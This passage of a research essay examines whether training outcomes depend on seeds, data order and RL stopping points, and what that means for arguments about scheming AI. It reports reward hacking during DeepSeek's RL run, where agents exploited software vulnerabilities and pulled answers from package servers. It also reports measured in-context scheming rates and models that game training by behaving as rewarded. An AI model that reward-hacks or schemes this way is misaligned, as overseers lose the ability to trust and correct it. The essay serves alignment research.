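At the start of training, changing a single weight was enough to send the two copies to different basins. The same changes had much less effect after only 0.5% of the run. Halfway through, only very large changes, about a tenth of the scale of the starting weights, produced any barrier.

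Kwok and colleagues tried to match up equivalent neurons, in case the copies differed only in the order of their neurons, but this didn't lower the barriers. The copies' internal representations also differed, and averaging two copies' outputs tended to give better accuracy when the copies had diverged more. So the copies had probably learned somewhat different functions, even though they performed about equally well.

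A wider, shallower network and a slower warm-up each made training more stable, but even together they didn't remove the sensitivity at the start of training. Weight decay increased that sensitivity, even though it can erase the effect of a network's initial scale.

Pretrained networks were orders of magnitude more stable than new ones. Kwok and colleagues attribute the early sensitivity mainly to the state of the network, because changes in random directions also made new networks diverge. A pretrained network already has useful patterns in its weights, and later training mostly builds on them, while a random network has no such structure to keep its training stable.

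More pretraining didn't always add stability, though. Kwok and colleagues took copies of BERT after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining and fine-tuned them on several language tasks. On two of the tasks, the barriers were largest for the copies with the most pretraining. Stability also fell with longer pretraining when they fine-tuned OLMo on maths problems. They suggest that the models had become brittle in the way Springer and colleagues describe for overtrained models.

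In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li and colleagues found much fainter traces of the starting weights. They trained four small language models on the same text in the same order, changing only the starting weights. After about 10 billion tokens, their test matched each trained model to its own untrained version but not to another model's. They had to combine many small correlations in the final hidden layer to detect the signal, and they didn't show that it affects what a model does with ordinary text.

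### Do repeated runs refuse the same requests?

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) provides a test more relevant to safety. A jailbreak is a prompt that tries to trick a model into answering a harmful request. The researchers started with 75 billion-parameter models, pretrained with three seeds on each of 25 data sets. They gave two copies of each model the same safety training, with the examples in a different order for each copy, which produced 150 finished models.

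They then collected 20 answers from every model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts and recorded how often it failed to refuse. For each pair of models, they calculated how strongly these rates correlated across prompts. Twenty answers give only a rough estimate, which would lower the correlation even between identical models, so they corrected it:

corrected correlation = r/√(ρ₁ρ₂)

where r is the measured correlation, and ρ₁ and ρ₂ measure how consistent each model's own results are between one half of its answers and the other.

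| What the two models share | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretrained model | 0.984 |
| The same data set, but different pretraining seeds | 0.811 |
| Neither the pretraining run nor the data set | 0.779 |

The order of the examples in safety training therefore made almost no difference, while a new pretraining run made a substantial one. Changing the pretraining data as well added only a little more. The correlation of 0.811 is high partly because some prompts are harder to resist than others, which raises the correlation between any two models. On a subset of prompts where Chang and colleagues could subtract this shared difficulty, the gap in correlation between models that shared a pretraining run and models that didn't grew from 0.21 to 0.53.

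The data set accounted for about 49% of the variation in how often models failed to refuse overall, the pretraining run for 32% and the order of safety training for 19%. Knowing the recipe helps predict how often a model will fail much more than it helps predict which prompts the model will fail on.

Chang and colleagues also repeated one pretraining run twice with its original seed. The only differences were in hardware, software, and the tiny rounding errors that arise when graphics chips add numbers in a different order. The models correlated at only 0.844, much closer to the figure for different seeds than to the figure for a shared pretrained model. Sharing just the starting weights, or just the data order, did not make the models detectably more similar. This is what we would expect from the butterfly effect. So developers can't reproduce a model exactly by fixing the seed unless they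 also control the rounding errors.

Fine-tuning looks less path dependent here than in the BERT experiments. This may be partly because safety training included many requests like those in the test, whereas BERT's training data did little to favour syntax over the shortcut. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) also points to low path dependence in fine-tuning. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 32 billion parameters on risky financial advice, which makes a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects too. They varied the learning-rate schedule and looked for runs that fitted the advice at least as well but behaved better on other subjects. They found no meaningful cases, and the apparent differences shrank as they tested on more questions. However, all these runs started from the same model and trained only a small set of added weights, so they may all have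 stayed in one basin.

The order of whole training stages may matter more than the order of examples within a stage. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) describes a model whose developers swapped the last two stages of post-training. The two orders' results differed by 2.5 to 3.2 times the spread between seeds. But the developers ran each order only once, so the result is suggestive at best.

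### Models that look alike until further training

Two models can pass the same tests and still respond differently to further training. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) showed this in *Similar Models Learn Differently* with OLMo-2-1B, a model with a billion parameters. They took a checkpoint from 49 billion tokens into pretraining and trained six copies of it, each on another 500 million tokens from a different source: ordinary web text, differently filtered web text, writing about norms and values, safety text, maths, or synthetic educational text. The safety text described harmful situations and included unsafe draft replies with criticism of them.

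All six branches then went through the same instruction tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, including refusals of harmful requests in this case. Afterwards, the web and safety branches scored within about a point of each other on refusal, following instructions and general ability. If anything, the safety branch refused slightly less often.

The last stage was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. For a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻, the loss is

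−ln σ(β[ln(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − ln(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))])

where π is the model's probability for an answer, π₀ is the same probability before this stage, σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly the loss discourages the model from moving away from its starting point. The 60,000 pairs of answers were mostly about being helpful, and nothing in this stage was aimed at refusal. As with a − b in the two-weight example, the training target left refusal largely free to change as a side effect.

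Averaged over three benchmarks and three seeds, refusal of harmful requests fell by 32.2 percentage points in the web branch and 24.0 in the safety branch. The overall size of the weight changes was almost identical in the two branches, so the safety branch's smaller drop wasn't simply due to DPO changing it less.

Most of the other sources gave little or no consistent protection. The writing about norms contained more explicit refusals than the safety text, yet it had almost no overall effect. The educational text helped on one benchmark but not much on another. Lu and colleagues conclude that the model wasn't just copying refusal phrases, though they didn't find out what had changed inside it.

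Lu and colleagues' reversed-order control tests path dependence. They gave two branches the same safety text and the same filtered web text, in opposite orders, followed by the same later stages. Their main comparison isn't strictly a test of path dependence, because its branches trained on different data.

| Training before the later stages | AdvBench | BeaverTails | XSTest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
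| Web text only | 11.7 | 33.0 | 51.9 | 32.2 |
| Safety text only | 8.4 | 27.8 | 35.7 | 24.0 |
| Filtered web text, then safety text | 2.6 | 25.2 | 34.8 | 20.9 |
| Safety text, then filtered web text | 12.7 | 44.2 | 50.7 | 35.9 |

The branch that saw the safety text last lost about 21 points of refusal on average across the three benchmarks. The branch that saw it first lost about 36, and the protection disappeared. Both branches had seen the same text, so the difference came from its order.

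The effect also appeared with reinforcement learning. When Lu and colleagues rewarded the models for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, both branches reached about 59% accuracy. During this training, refusal fell by 16.9 points in the web branch and 6.1 in the safety branch. In a similar comparison in Pythia, refusal fell by 25.3 and 10.5 points after DPO, although those branches didn't start equally matched.

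How far this applies to frontier models depends on the size of the final window relative to the rest of pretraining. At 49 billion tokens, the 500 million extra tokens were about 1% of what the model had already seen, and the safety text saved 9.1 points of refusal on the full set of prompts. At 504 billion tokens, they were about 0.1%, and the benefit was 3.0 points, but seeds varied too much to be sure it was real. At 4 trillion, they were about 0.01%, and the benefit was half a point.

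Shrinking the window gave similar results to moving it later. At the original 49-billion-token point, 50 million tokens of safety text still had a clear effect, but 5 million had almost none. Lu and colleagues infer that the effect depends on the relative share of safety text. However, the latest checkpoint also differed from the others in that it still refused nearly everything on one benchmark after DPO, which left little room for a difference to appear there.

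In practice, the final part of pretraining might also be much larger than 0.01%. The low-rate phase at the end of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's run was 11% of its tokens. Lu and colleagues' results suggest that changing the data for a stage that long could affect how the model responds to later training. Nobody has tested this at such a scale, and the effect could level off or change direction.

The safety branch also refused more harmless requests and lost about 0.9 points of general ability, and a classifier found at most a weak difference in how harmful its answers were. So the experiment is stronger evidence that an old difference can stay hidden than that safety text late in pretraining makes a model safer.

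The hidden difference raises a concern about scheming because developers who compared the two branches after instruction tuning would have considered them interchangeable. If a model's goals depended on its history in a similar way, runs that matched after one training stage could still diverge after the next.

### Seeds and scheming at frontier scale

No published study appears to have measured scheming across repeated runs of a frontier model. Apollo Research's *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* comes closest, comparing an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 with the released one. When the prompt gave the model no particular goal, the released version schemed about half as often. When the prompt pushed the model strongly towards a goal, the rates didn't differ significantly. But the two versions were stages in developing one model, and Anthropic may have deliberately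 changed the training between them, so the comparison doesn't show how much the scheming rate depends on chance.

Cost is an obvious reason for the gap. Chang and colleagues mention ten training runs of 7-billion-parameter models that each took about 15,000 hours on a single high-end chip, and frontier runs are far larger.

Repeated runs of larger models might resemble each other more than runs of the small models in these studies do. Fehlauer and colleagues found that larger models became alike again faster. In Chang and colleagues' experiments, sharing a pretraining run had a somewhat smaller effect at a billion parameters than at 150 or 300 million. Neither trend was measured beyond a billion parameters, and the second is slight, so they are weak evidence that path dependence vanishes at the frontier. Still, they are a reason not to assume that frontier models vary as much between runs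 as small ones.

Even if a frontier training run were repeated, ruling out occasional schemers would take many runs. If each run independently had a 26% chance of producing a schemer, there would still be about a 5% chance that none of ten runs produced one. A smaller set of runs could easily have missed the two outliers in *PolyPythias*. Those outliers showed up in the loss, but a schemer could have a normal loss.

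## Do reinforcement learning runs continue until reward stops rising?

Most of the runs compared so far were pretraining runs or short rounds of fine-tuning. Frontier developers follow these with reinforcement learning (RL). If they continued RL until nothing was left to improve, what the model was like at the start of RL might not matter. In the runs they have described, developers usually stopped earlier and often changed the tasks along the way.

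### What a run optimises

Researchers call the model in training the policy, π. The aim of an RL run is to raise

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref)

where x is a task, y is the model's answer, r is the reward, and E is the average over tasks and answers. The second part is the KL penalty. It charges the model for moving away from a reference model π_ref, usually the one the run started from, and β sets the size of the charge. The reward can come from a program that checks a maths answer or runs code against tests. It can also come from a reward model, a network that predicts how people would judge an answer.

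In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used method, the model writes several answers to each task in a batch. Each answer gets a score r_i, and in the simplest version its advantage is

A_i = r_i − mean(r)

where the mean is over all answers to the same task. One or more updates then make answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, which completes the step. Suppose a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. If 4 of 16 answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. If all 16 get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

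Reward can stop rising far below its maximum because the model learns nothing from a group of answers that all get the same reward. If it solves a task once in a thousand tries, a group of 16 answers has only a 1.6% chance of containing a right one, so the model almost never learns from the task. For the same reason, training doesn't favor an honest motive over a scheming one if both lead to equally good answers.

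### Stopping early to avoid overoptimisation

Developers who use a reward model have a good reason not to maximise reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the problem in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They let a large "gold" reward model stand in for human judgement, trained smaller reward models on its verdicts, and then trained policies against the smaller ones. The smaller model's score kept rising as training went on, but the gold score rose and then fell. For RL, they fitted the gold score, measured from its starting level, with

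gold score = d(α − γ ln d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point, and α and γ are fitted constants. This curve peaks at d = e^(α/γ − 1) and returns to its starting level at d = e^(α/γ), which is 2.7 times as far out. A policy that moves further than that is worse than the one the run started from, however well the reward model scores it.

In these experiments, a KL penalty kept the policy closer to its start but didn't improve the gold score at a given distance. Its effect resembled early stopping, which means ending a run, or choosing a checkpoint, before the training objective has stopped improving. Low path dependence arguments don't fit early-stopped runs well, because developers stop them to avoid the model that full optimisation would produce.

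Since then, developers have moved much of RL to tasks that a program can check. NVIDIA's report *Scaling Up RL* (2025) argues that rewards from these checks avoid the weaknesses of learned reward models. Many developers have also dropped the KL penalty. The Allen Institute for AI did so for its open Olmo 3 models, and *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that this didn't lead to overoptimisation or unstable training.

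But models can exploit programs too. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports frequent attempts at reward hacking, or getting a high score without doing the task as intended. Some agents used recently disclosed software vulnerabilities, and some obtained answers from servers that were only supposed to supply software packages. DeepSeek responded by restricting what the agents could reach on the machine and the network, and may not have ended the run because of the exploits. Some tasks also lack a reliable checker. Olmo 3's developers used another language model to grade open-ended chat, where the problem that Gao and colleagues described could still arise.

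### How quickly do scores level off?

If exploitation doesn't end a run, the next thing to know is how much more training would help. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of held-out maths problems that a model solves:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here C is the compute spent on RL so far, R₀ is the starting score, and A is the ceiling the score would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises around that point.

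Suppose B is 1. A run that stops at three times C_mid achieves 1/(1 + 1/3), or 75%, of the possible gain. Reaching 90% takes nine times C_mid, and reaching 99% takes 99 times. A developer at 90% who doubled the run's total compute would reach only about 95%. The compute needed to reach 90% depends heavily on the exponent. It is 9^(1/B) times C_mid, which is 3 times C_mid if B is 2 and 81 times if B is 0.5.

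Khatri and colleagues' longest run trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 7,400 steps, which took 100,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip). A curve fitted to the first half of the run closely predicted the second half. They also trained a larger mixture-of-experts model for 7,100 steps, and a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours predicted its scores out to about 45,000 GPU-hours. These recipes were unusually stable, whereas some of the other design choices they tested became unstable after about 4,000 GPU-hours.

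The ceiling A depends on the training recipe. When Khatri and colleagues computed the model's last layer at higher numerical precision, the estimated ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61. Changing the loss function or the batch size also shifted it. A run that has levelled off near 0.52 has not found the best policy for its objective, because the same network could do better on the same tasks with higher precision. Such a plateau doesn't fit low path dependence, under which training can in effect reach every optimal solution.

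Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, note that the plateau usually appears only late in training, far beyond the reach of most runs with limited compute. Before that, a simpler log-linear law often works about as well:

R(C) = R₀ + B_lin ln(C/C_ref)

where B_lin and C_ref are fitted constants. Every doubling of compute then adds the same amount, B_lin × ln 2. The law can't hold forever, since no model can solve more than 100% of the problems, but it describes the middle of an S-curve well.

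To compare the two laws, Cheng and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. One run used 48,000 maths problems, and another added 5,000 coding problems. Both laws fitted these steps closely, so the researchers continued to step 350, at nearly twice the compute, to see which predicted the later scores better. The maths-only run kept improving steadily, closer to the log-linear law, while the mixed run began to level off, as the S-curve predicted. Extrapolation to twice the compute worked well for maths and average scores, but less well for coding and planning.

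A score reveals little about convergence. At step 200, the two models solved 87.4% and 88.3% of the problems in MATH500, a standard maths test, but they were apparently at very different distances from their ceilings. With compute measured in steps, the fits give B = 0.76 and C_mid = 207 for the maths-only run, which means it had made 49% of its possible gain. They give B = 1.33 and C_mid = 48 for the mixed run, which means it had made 87%. The 49% is uncertain because the fit put the maths-only ceiling at 100%, the highest value allowed, and Cheng and colleagues warn against treating fitted ceilings as real limits.

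### Why developers stop

Olmo 3 is an unusually clear case of a run that ended because of a budget and a release date. The developers released the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model after 750 RL steps, then continued the run and released the result as Olmo 3.1 after 2,300 steps. They stopped there because of limited compute, and noted that performance "had not yet fully saturated". A typical step in one of their main runs took about 1,000 seconds, mostly because the model wrote such long answers. At that pace, 2,300 steps would take almost four weeks.

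Other runs stop because the model gets worse. *Scaling Up RL* describes how NVIDIA's researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model in eight successive runs. Towards the end of the first run, training became unstable and held-out scores fell. The researchers reset the optimiser's state and made the current model the new reference for the KL penalty, and the scores rose again. They ended the third run when answers suddenly became much longer because the model kept repeating itself without stopping. In the fourth and fifth runs they penalised answers that failed to end properly, and progress slowed to a plateau. In the next two runs they doubled the number of answers per task from 16 to 32 and did two more resets. Scores began to rise again, so the model still had room to improve on those tasks when it reached the plateau.

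Training on one kind of task can also damage other abilities, which gives developers a reason to stop while the target score is still rising. In Cheng and colleagues' maths-only run, the Qwen model's instruction-following score fell from 66.2% to 59.6% and its tool-use score from 30.9% to 22.7%.

Another reason is loss of output diversity. Researchers track this with entropy,

H = −Σ p ln p

where p is the probability of each possible next token. Entropy is 0.69 if the model is choosing evenly between two tokens, but only 0.06 if it gives one of them 99%. Some decline is normal as a model learns which answers work. But a model that always writes the same answer gives GRPO nothing to compare, and learning stops.

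*Long-MDR* (2026), which describes RL for agents that do research with text and images, distinguishes this collapse from convergence. In its long runs, entropy sometimes dropped sharply while reward was still below the level the model could eventually reach. The developers diagnosed collapse when a sustained fall in entropy coincided with a plateau in reward. From the reward curve alone, the plateau could have been mistaken for the end of learning. They then returned to the last checkpoint before the collapse, lowered the learning rate and added a stronger bonus for varied output.

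How long an RL run can last may depend on earlier training. In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026), developers started RL from three checkpoints of the same 30-billion-parameter model, taken after 1, 8 and 16 passes over a set of worked examples. The runs from the first and last checkpoints eventually collapsed. After one pass, the model already used tools often but hadn't learned to use them well, and RL reinforced its mistakes. After 16 passes, it had partly overfitted to the examples. This is a practical form of path dependence, because the earlier stage determined whether a long RL run was possible.

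A flat reward curve can also mean that a run is too short, or its updates too small, to change the model much. In *Singularity-Bench* (2026), AI agents prepared models that then all went through the same five-hour RL stage, with 88 to 273 updates at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. Reward rose mainly for models that started with low reward, as they learned the expected answer format. For the three best models, it stayed flat or fell. The final scores therefore depended mostly on what the models were like before the RL stage.

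### What developers disclose

*Aryabhata 2* (2026) describes one of the longer published runs, which trained a model for science and maths questions. The developers trained the model for 300 steps to teach it the answer format, then for about 5,000 more on increasingly hard problems.

| Run | RL steps | State at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, maths only | 350 | Scores still rising |
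| Cheng and colleagues, maths and code | 350 | Scores levelling off |
| *Olmo 3*, 32 billion parameters | 750 | Released, but the run continued |
| Olmo 3.1, the same run | 2,300 | Out of compute, not fully saturated |
| *Aryabhata 2*, first two phases | About 5,300 | Another phase followed |
| Khatri and colleagues, 8 billion parameters | 7,400 | Scores still close to the predicted curve |

The size of a step differs between these runs. Cheng and colleagues' model wrote 8,192 answers per step, while Khatri and colleagues' standard set-up used 768. Khatri and colleagues describe their longest run as 3.5 times as long as ProRL, an earlier NVIDIA project, which would put ProRL at about 2,100 steps.

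DeepSeek discloses less about RL than about pretraining. The post-training section of *DeepSeek-V4* explains the method but gives no step counts or stopping rule. For V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek shows scores on coding tasks still rising as RL steps accumulate. This suggests that DeepSeek stopped training before those scores levelled off, but it doesn't show how long before.

Closed labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish their number of RL steps, learning rate or weight decay, or how they decide when to stop and which checkpoint to release. Khatri and colleagues could cite such labs' RL compute only as ratios, with a more than tenfold increase from OpenAI's o1 to o3 and a similar one from xAI's Grok-3 to Grok-4. Such increases would make little sense if the earlier models had already gained everything RL could offer. But the newer models may also have had new tasks and better methods,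 so we can't tell from the ratios how close any one run came to its ceiling. Cheng and colleagues cite a report by Meta that training scores for its Muse Spark model rose log-linearly with RL steps, with no visible plateau.

Even knowing a run's full length wouldn't show how long the model that developers keep was trained, because it may come from the middle of the run. *PragReST* (2026), a method for teaching models to understand implied meaning, scored every checkpoint on new questions with the same measure used as the training reward, and kept the best one. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) reports that most papers on RL with checkable rewards don't specify how they chose a checkpoint. In that study's own comparisons, taking the best checkpoint for each test instead of one at a fixed point raised average scores by 1.7 to 2 points. Choosing a checkpoint this way is early stopping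 after the fact, at whichever point scored best on the selection test.

### Weight decay barely acts during RL

A run that reached its highest reward would still need time to settle among the models that earn that reward. In pretraining, weight decay can contribute to this settling, and cumulative weight decay (λΣη) measures how much.

Each of Cheng and colleagues' steps included four updates, so 200 steps made 800 updates at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. The learning rates sum to 0.0008. They don't report a decay coefficient, but with 0.1, the value that DeepSeek uses in pretraining,

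λΣη = 0.1 × 800 × 10⁻⁶ = 0.00008

V4.1-Flash reached about 9 in pretraining, more than 100,000 times as much. At 0.00008, the weights that entered RL keep 99.992% of their original size, apart from what the reward changes. The difference a − b in the two-weight example would also shrink by only 0.008%.

Longer runs would remove only slightly more of a − b. NVIDIA used twice Cheng and colleagues' learning rate, also with four updates per step. With those settings and a weight decay of 0.1, a run of 7,400 steps would remove about 0.6% of a − b. Removing 99% at Cheng and colleagues' learning rate and the same decay would take 46 million updates. Batch noise would act even more slowly, since Li, Wang and Arora's estimate of 1/η² steps for plain SGD gives a trillion steps at that learning rate.

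Reward acts much faster than the general pressures towards small weights or flat solutions, which have almost no time to take effect. In the same 800 updates, the maths-only Qwen model's score on AIME 2024, a hard maths competition, rose from 14.3% to 33.1%. RL can therefore change behaviour a great deal when the reward favours the change. Unrewarded behaviour can also shift as a side effect, as refusals did in Lu and colleagues' experiments, but such side effects depend on the tasks and the starting model. There is no reason to expect them to lead to the simplest model among those with equal reward.

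This weakens the simplicity argument for schemers in RL. If a schemer and an honest model earn the same reward and the schemer has the simpler goal, RL would have to run vastly longer than any published run before weight decay could replace the honest model with the schemer. A schemer could still arise in RL if its goal earned more reward during training, or if pretraining had already made such a goal likely.

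### The objective moves

Developers also change what they reward during training. *Aryabhata 2* made the questions harder whenever the model's accuracy reward stayed above 0.7 for about 20 consecutive steps, and adjusted the mix of subjects according to the model's test results. Reward can then stay level while the model keeps improving, because the tasks get harder. NVIDIA's researchers added instruction-following tasks in their third run and a penalty for unfinished answers in their fourth. Each time they reset the reference model, they also changed the KL penalty, so a policy that was heavily penalized under the old objective was only lightly penalized under the new one.

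DeepSeek routinely changes its training tasks. Its staff and partners use the latest model in their work and report failures, which the company turns into new tasks. Other AI agents build coding tasks, check them for errors and ways to cheat, and repair or adjust them. Whenever a task appears in a new RL run, DeepSeek uses the model's attempts to check it again. The company says better tasks and environments account for essentially all the gains from this part of V4.1-Flash's training, which used no new algorithms.

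DeepSeek also extends training across several runs by merging checkpoints from runs with different tools or settings and starting the next run from the merged model. *Aryabhata 2* reports merging several earlier checkpoints when reward stopped improving. A merged model can have weights that no single run reached, so training may continue from a new point after one run plateaus.

The grader can also change during training. For tasks that are hard to check, DeepSeek-V4 learns to produce answers and to judge them against written criteria at the same time. As its judgement changes, the same answer might receive a different reward. If the run converged, it would converge to a policy and a judge that suit each other, and a different training path might lead to a different pair.

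These changes make it hard to say what a fully converged frontier model would have converged to. If developers add a task near the end, the model has little time to adapt to it, however long it has trained on the others. New tasks might remove a scheming goal that had survived the old ones, if they reward behaviour that the goal doesn't support. They would not change a schemer that recognised them as training and behaved as they rewarded.

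DeepSeek-V4's last stage adds a further complication. The company used RL to train separate specialists in areas such as maths, coding and following instructions. It then trained a single model to imitate more than ten of them by minimising

Σ wᵢ KL(π‖πᵢ)

where πᵢ is a specialist and wᵢ is its weight. This stage, called on-policy distillation, replaced the mixed RL stage that DeepSeek had used for its previous model. Even if it converged completely, the result would be the best match to the specialists, and not the model that earns the most reward. Any habit that a specialist still had when its own RL run stopped would be part of what the final model learned to copy.

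## Would fully converged reinforcement learning erase the starting model?

If developers kept the tasks and the grader fixed and continued an RL run until the model stopped changing, the model could still keep the preferences it started with, because RL doesn't select between behaviours that earn the same reward.

### What a KL penalty preserves

For a single task, with the starting model π₀ as the reference, the KL-penalised objective is

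J(π) = Σ π(y)[r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π₀(y))]

where the sum runs over all possible answers y. Now define a new policy,

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for r(y) and substituting it into the objective gives

J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π‖π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence is zero only when the two policies match, so π* is the only optimal policy. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the starting model as a prior belief and the reward as evidence that updates it.

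Every run that fully optimises this objective from the same starting model π₀ ends at the same π*. The RL stage could therefore have low path dependence while its result still depends on everything that shaped π₀, including any accidents of pretraining.

Suppose the starting model uses answer pattern B once for every million uses of pattern A. If both earn the same reward, the factor exp(r/β) cancels, and the odds of B to A stay at one to a million however long training lasts. If B earns more, its odds are multiplied by exp(Δr/β), where Δr is the difference in reward.

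| Reward edge of B | β | Odds of B multiply by | Final odds, B to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any | 1 | 1 to 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 2.7 | 1 to 370,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 22,000 | 1 to 45 |
| 0.2 | 0.01 | 485 million | 485 to 1 |

With β = 0.01, B must earn about 0.14 more reward than A to become equally likely. Convergence can therefore erase the starting odds when one behaviour clearly earns more, but it doesn't change them when both earn the same.

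Real training only approximates this optimum. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that GRPO and similar methods optimise stand-ins for the exact objective. A network may also be unable to represent π*. According to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), when this happens, a weak penalty pushes the model towards giving only a few of the correct answers, since a network can easily learn to repeat one answer.

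A strong penalty preserves more of the starting model but sometimes leads to much lower scores. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) reports tests on a Qwen model with half a billion parameters. With β at 0.3, the model's answers on the PantryPlan task stayed about as varied as the starting model's, and at least one of eight attempts succeeded 82.5% of the time. On the MathIR task, the same penalty gave a success rate of only 20.7% by that measure, while a method that rehearsed earlier correct solutions reached 81.6%. Developers who want high scores therefore have a reason to weaken or drop the penalty, as many have.

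### Training without a penalty

Without a penalty, any mixture of top-scoring answers is optimal, so the starting model and the course of training determine which mixture the run ends with.

Suppose a model chooses between answers A, B and C with probabilities proportional to e^θ, where each answer has its own adjustable θ. A and B are right and score 1, and C is wrong and scores 0. If training follows the gradient of the average reward in tiny steps, then

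rate of change of θ_A = p_A × p_C

rate of change of θ_B = p_B × p_C

where p is each answer's current probability. The right answer that was likelier at the start gains faster, although both earn the same reward.

| Stage | A | B | C | Odds, A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 10% | 70% | 2 to 1 |
| Later | 80% | 13% | 7% | 6 to 1 |
| Much later | 98% | 2% | Under 0.1% | 51 to 1 |

Getting from the second stage to the third takes roughly 50 times as long as reaching the second. Over that time, average reward rises only from 93% to just over 99.9%, but B almost disappears, and with unlimited training it disappears completely. Here, continuing to train after the reward has nearly levelled off magnifies a small initial preference.

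A different objective could remove this dependence. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability, so that rare successes count for more. The model then tends to produce outcomes in proportion to their reward, so at full convergence A and B would be equally likely whatever their starting odds. However, developers generally maximise ordinary average reward.

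### What carries over to new tasks

These calculations cover only tasks the model trains on, but scheming would appear on other tasks. Cheng and colleagues analysed this in an idealised setting, where the model first chooses a strategy from a fixed library and then uses it to write an answer.

The theorem requires several assumptions:

- Both choices follow a linear softmax policy, in which probabilities are proportional to e raised to a weighted sum of the task's features.
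- Training changes the weights but never the features.
- The features of different training tasks are orthogonal, so learning one training task doesn't affect the others.
- The features let the model separate right answers from wrong ones on every training task.
- Training takes infinitely small steps.

For a new task, each strategy has a certain amount of training support. This is the sum of the new task's overlaps with the training tasks for which the strategy is valid. Cheng and colleagues proved what happens if training converges with a KL penalty and the penalty then shrinks towards zero. The final policy is the starting policy restricted to the strategies with the most support:

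π_RL(z|x′) = π₀(z|x′) / π₀(S|x′)

for each strategy z in S, and zero for all others. Here x′ is the new task, S is the set of best-supported strategies, and π₀(S|x′) is the total probability that the starting model gave them.

Suppose the starting model would try algebra on a new problem 60% of the time, exhaustive search 30% and a symmetry argument 10%. Two training problems resemble the new one equally. Search and symmetry work on both, but algebra works on only one. Training reduces the model's use of algebra on the new problem to zero and raises search to 75% and symmetry to 25%, preserving their three-to-one ratio from the starting model. If only algebra works on the new problem, the model can no longer solve it.

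Cheng and colleagues also note that with no penalty, the policy collapses onto whichever valid strategies were most likely at the start, as it does onto A in the three-answer example. With any penalty, however small, the final result is different, because given unlimited time the penalty pulls the odds back to their starting values. But a run of ordinary length might stop long before then.

Their measurements partly fit this picture. For each of 240 questions, they took 16 responses from the Qwen model before its maths-only run and 16 from after it, and used another language model to group the responses by strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one coding question, eight of the original responses used binary search, six compared pairs with nested loops and two used another method. After RL, all 16 used binary search. Binary search was already the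 most common strategy before RL, but it is also faster than comparing every pair, so a difference in reward may have contributed.

The theorem shows that full convergence need not remove the starting model's influence. It can't show how much influence remains in a real network, where features change during training and the set of strategies might grow. In this idealised setting, if training supported scheming and honesty equally, the odds between them would stay the same as in the starting model. This limits what can be predicted by counting possible goals.

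### Random fluctuations that build up

RL estimates each update from a limited number of sampled answers, so each update is partly random. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studies how this randomness accumulates. It begins with a process in which a model repeatedly trains on its own answers and every answer earns a reward of 1, so there is nothing to learn and the weights don't move on average.

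Sampling noise tends to reduce diversity even when it favours no pattern on average. Suppose the model uses two patterns half the time each, and chance shifts one of them to 60% or 40% with equal probability. Its average probability is still 50%, but entropy falls from 0.693 to 0.673 either way. Huang, Yan and colleagues proved that such noise lowers expected entropy whenever entropy is a concave function of the weights along the possible updates, meaning that its graph curves downwards like a hill, though a single update can still raise entropy.

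The extension of the result to RL is supported by argument and experiment but not fully proved. One experiment compared ways of calculating the advantage. Subtracting an average reward leaves the expected update roughly unchanged but makes individual updates less noisy. Models trained this way lost entropy more slowly and ended with similar reward, which suggests that noise caused some of the entropy loss.

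This kind of drift would make longer training more path dependent. If patterns A and B earn equal reward, one run could end up with A and another with B by chance, and the runs could move further apart with each step. In the simplest case, where only noise affects the outcome and one pattern eventually takes over, each pattern's chance of winning equals its starting probability. A pattern that began at one in a million would almost always vanish. The outcome would therefore depend on both the starting model and chance events during the run. The proof doesn't establish how quickly one pattern would take over in a large model.

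*Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li et al., 2026) describes a similar problem in GRPO, which tends to reinforce the first high-reward solution it finds and stop exploring others. The solution it finds first depends on both the starting model and luck.

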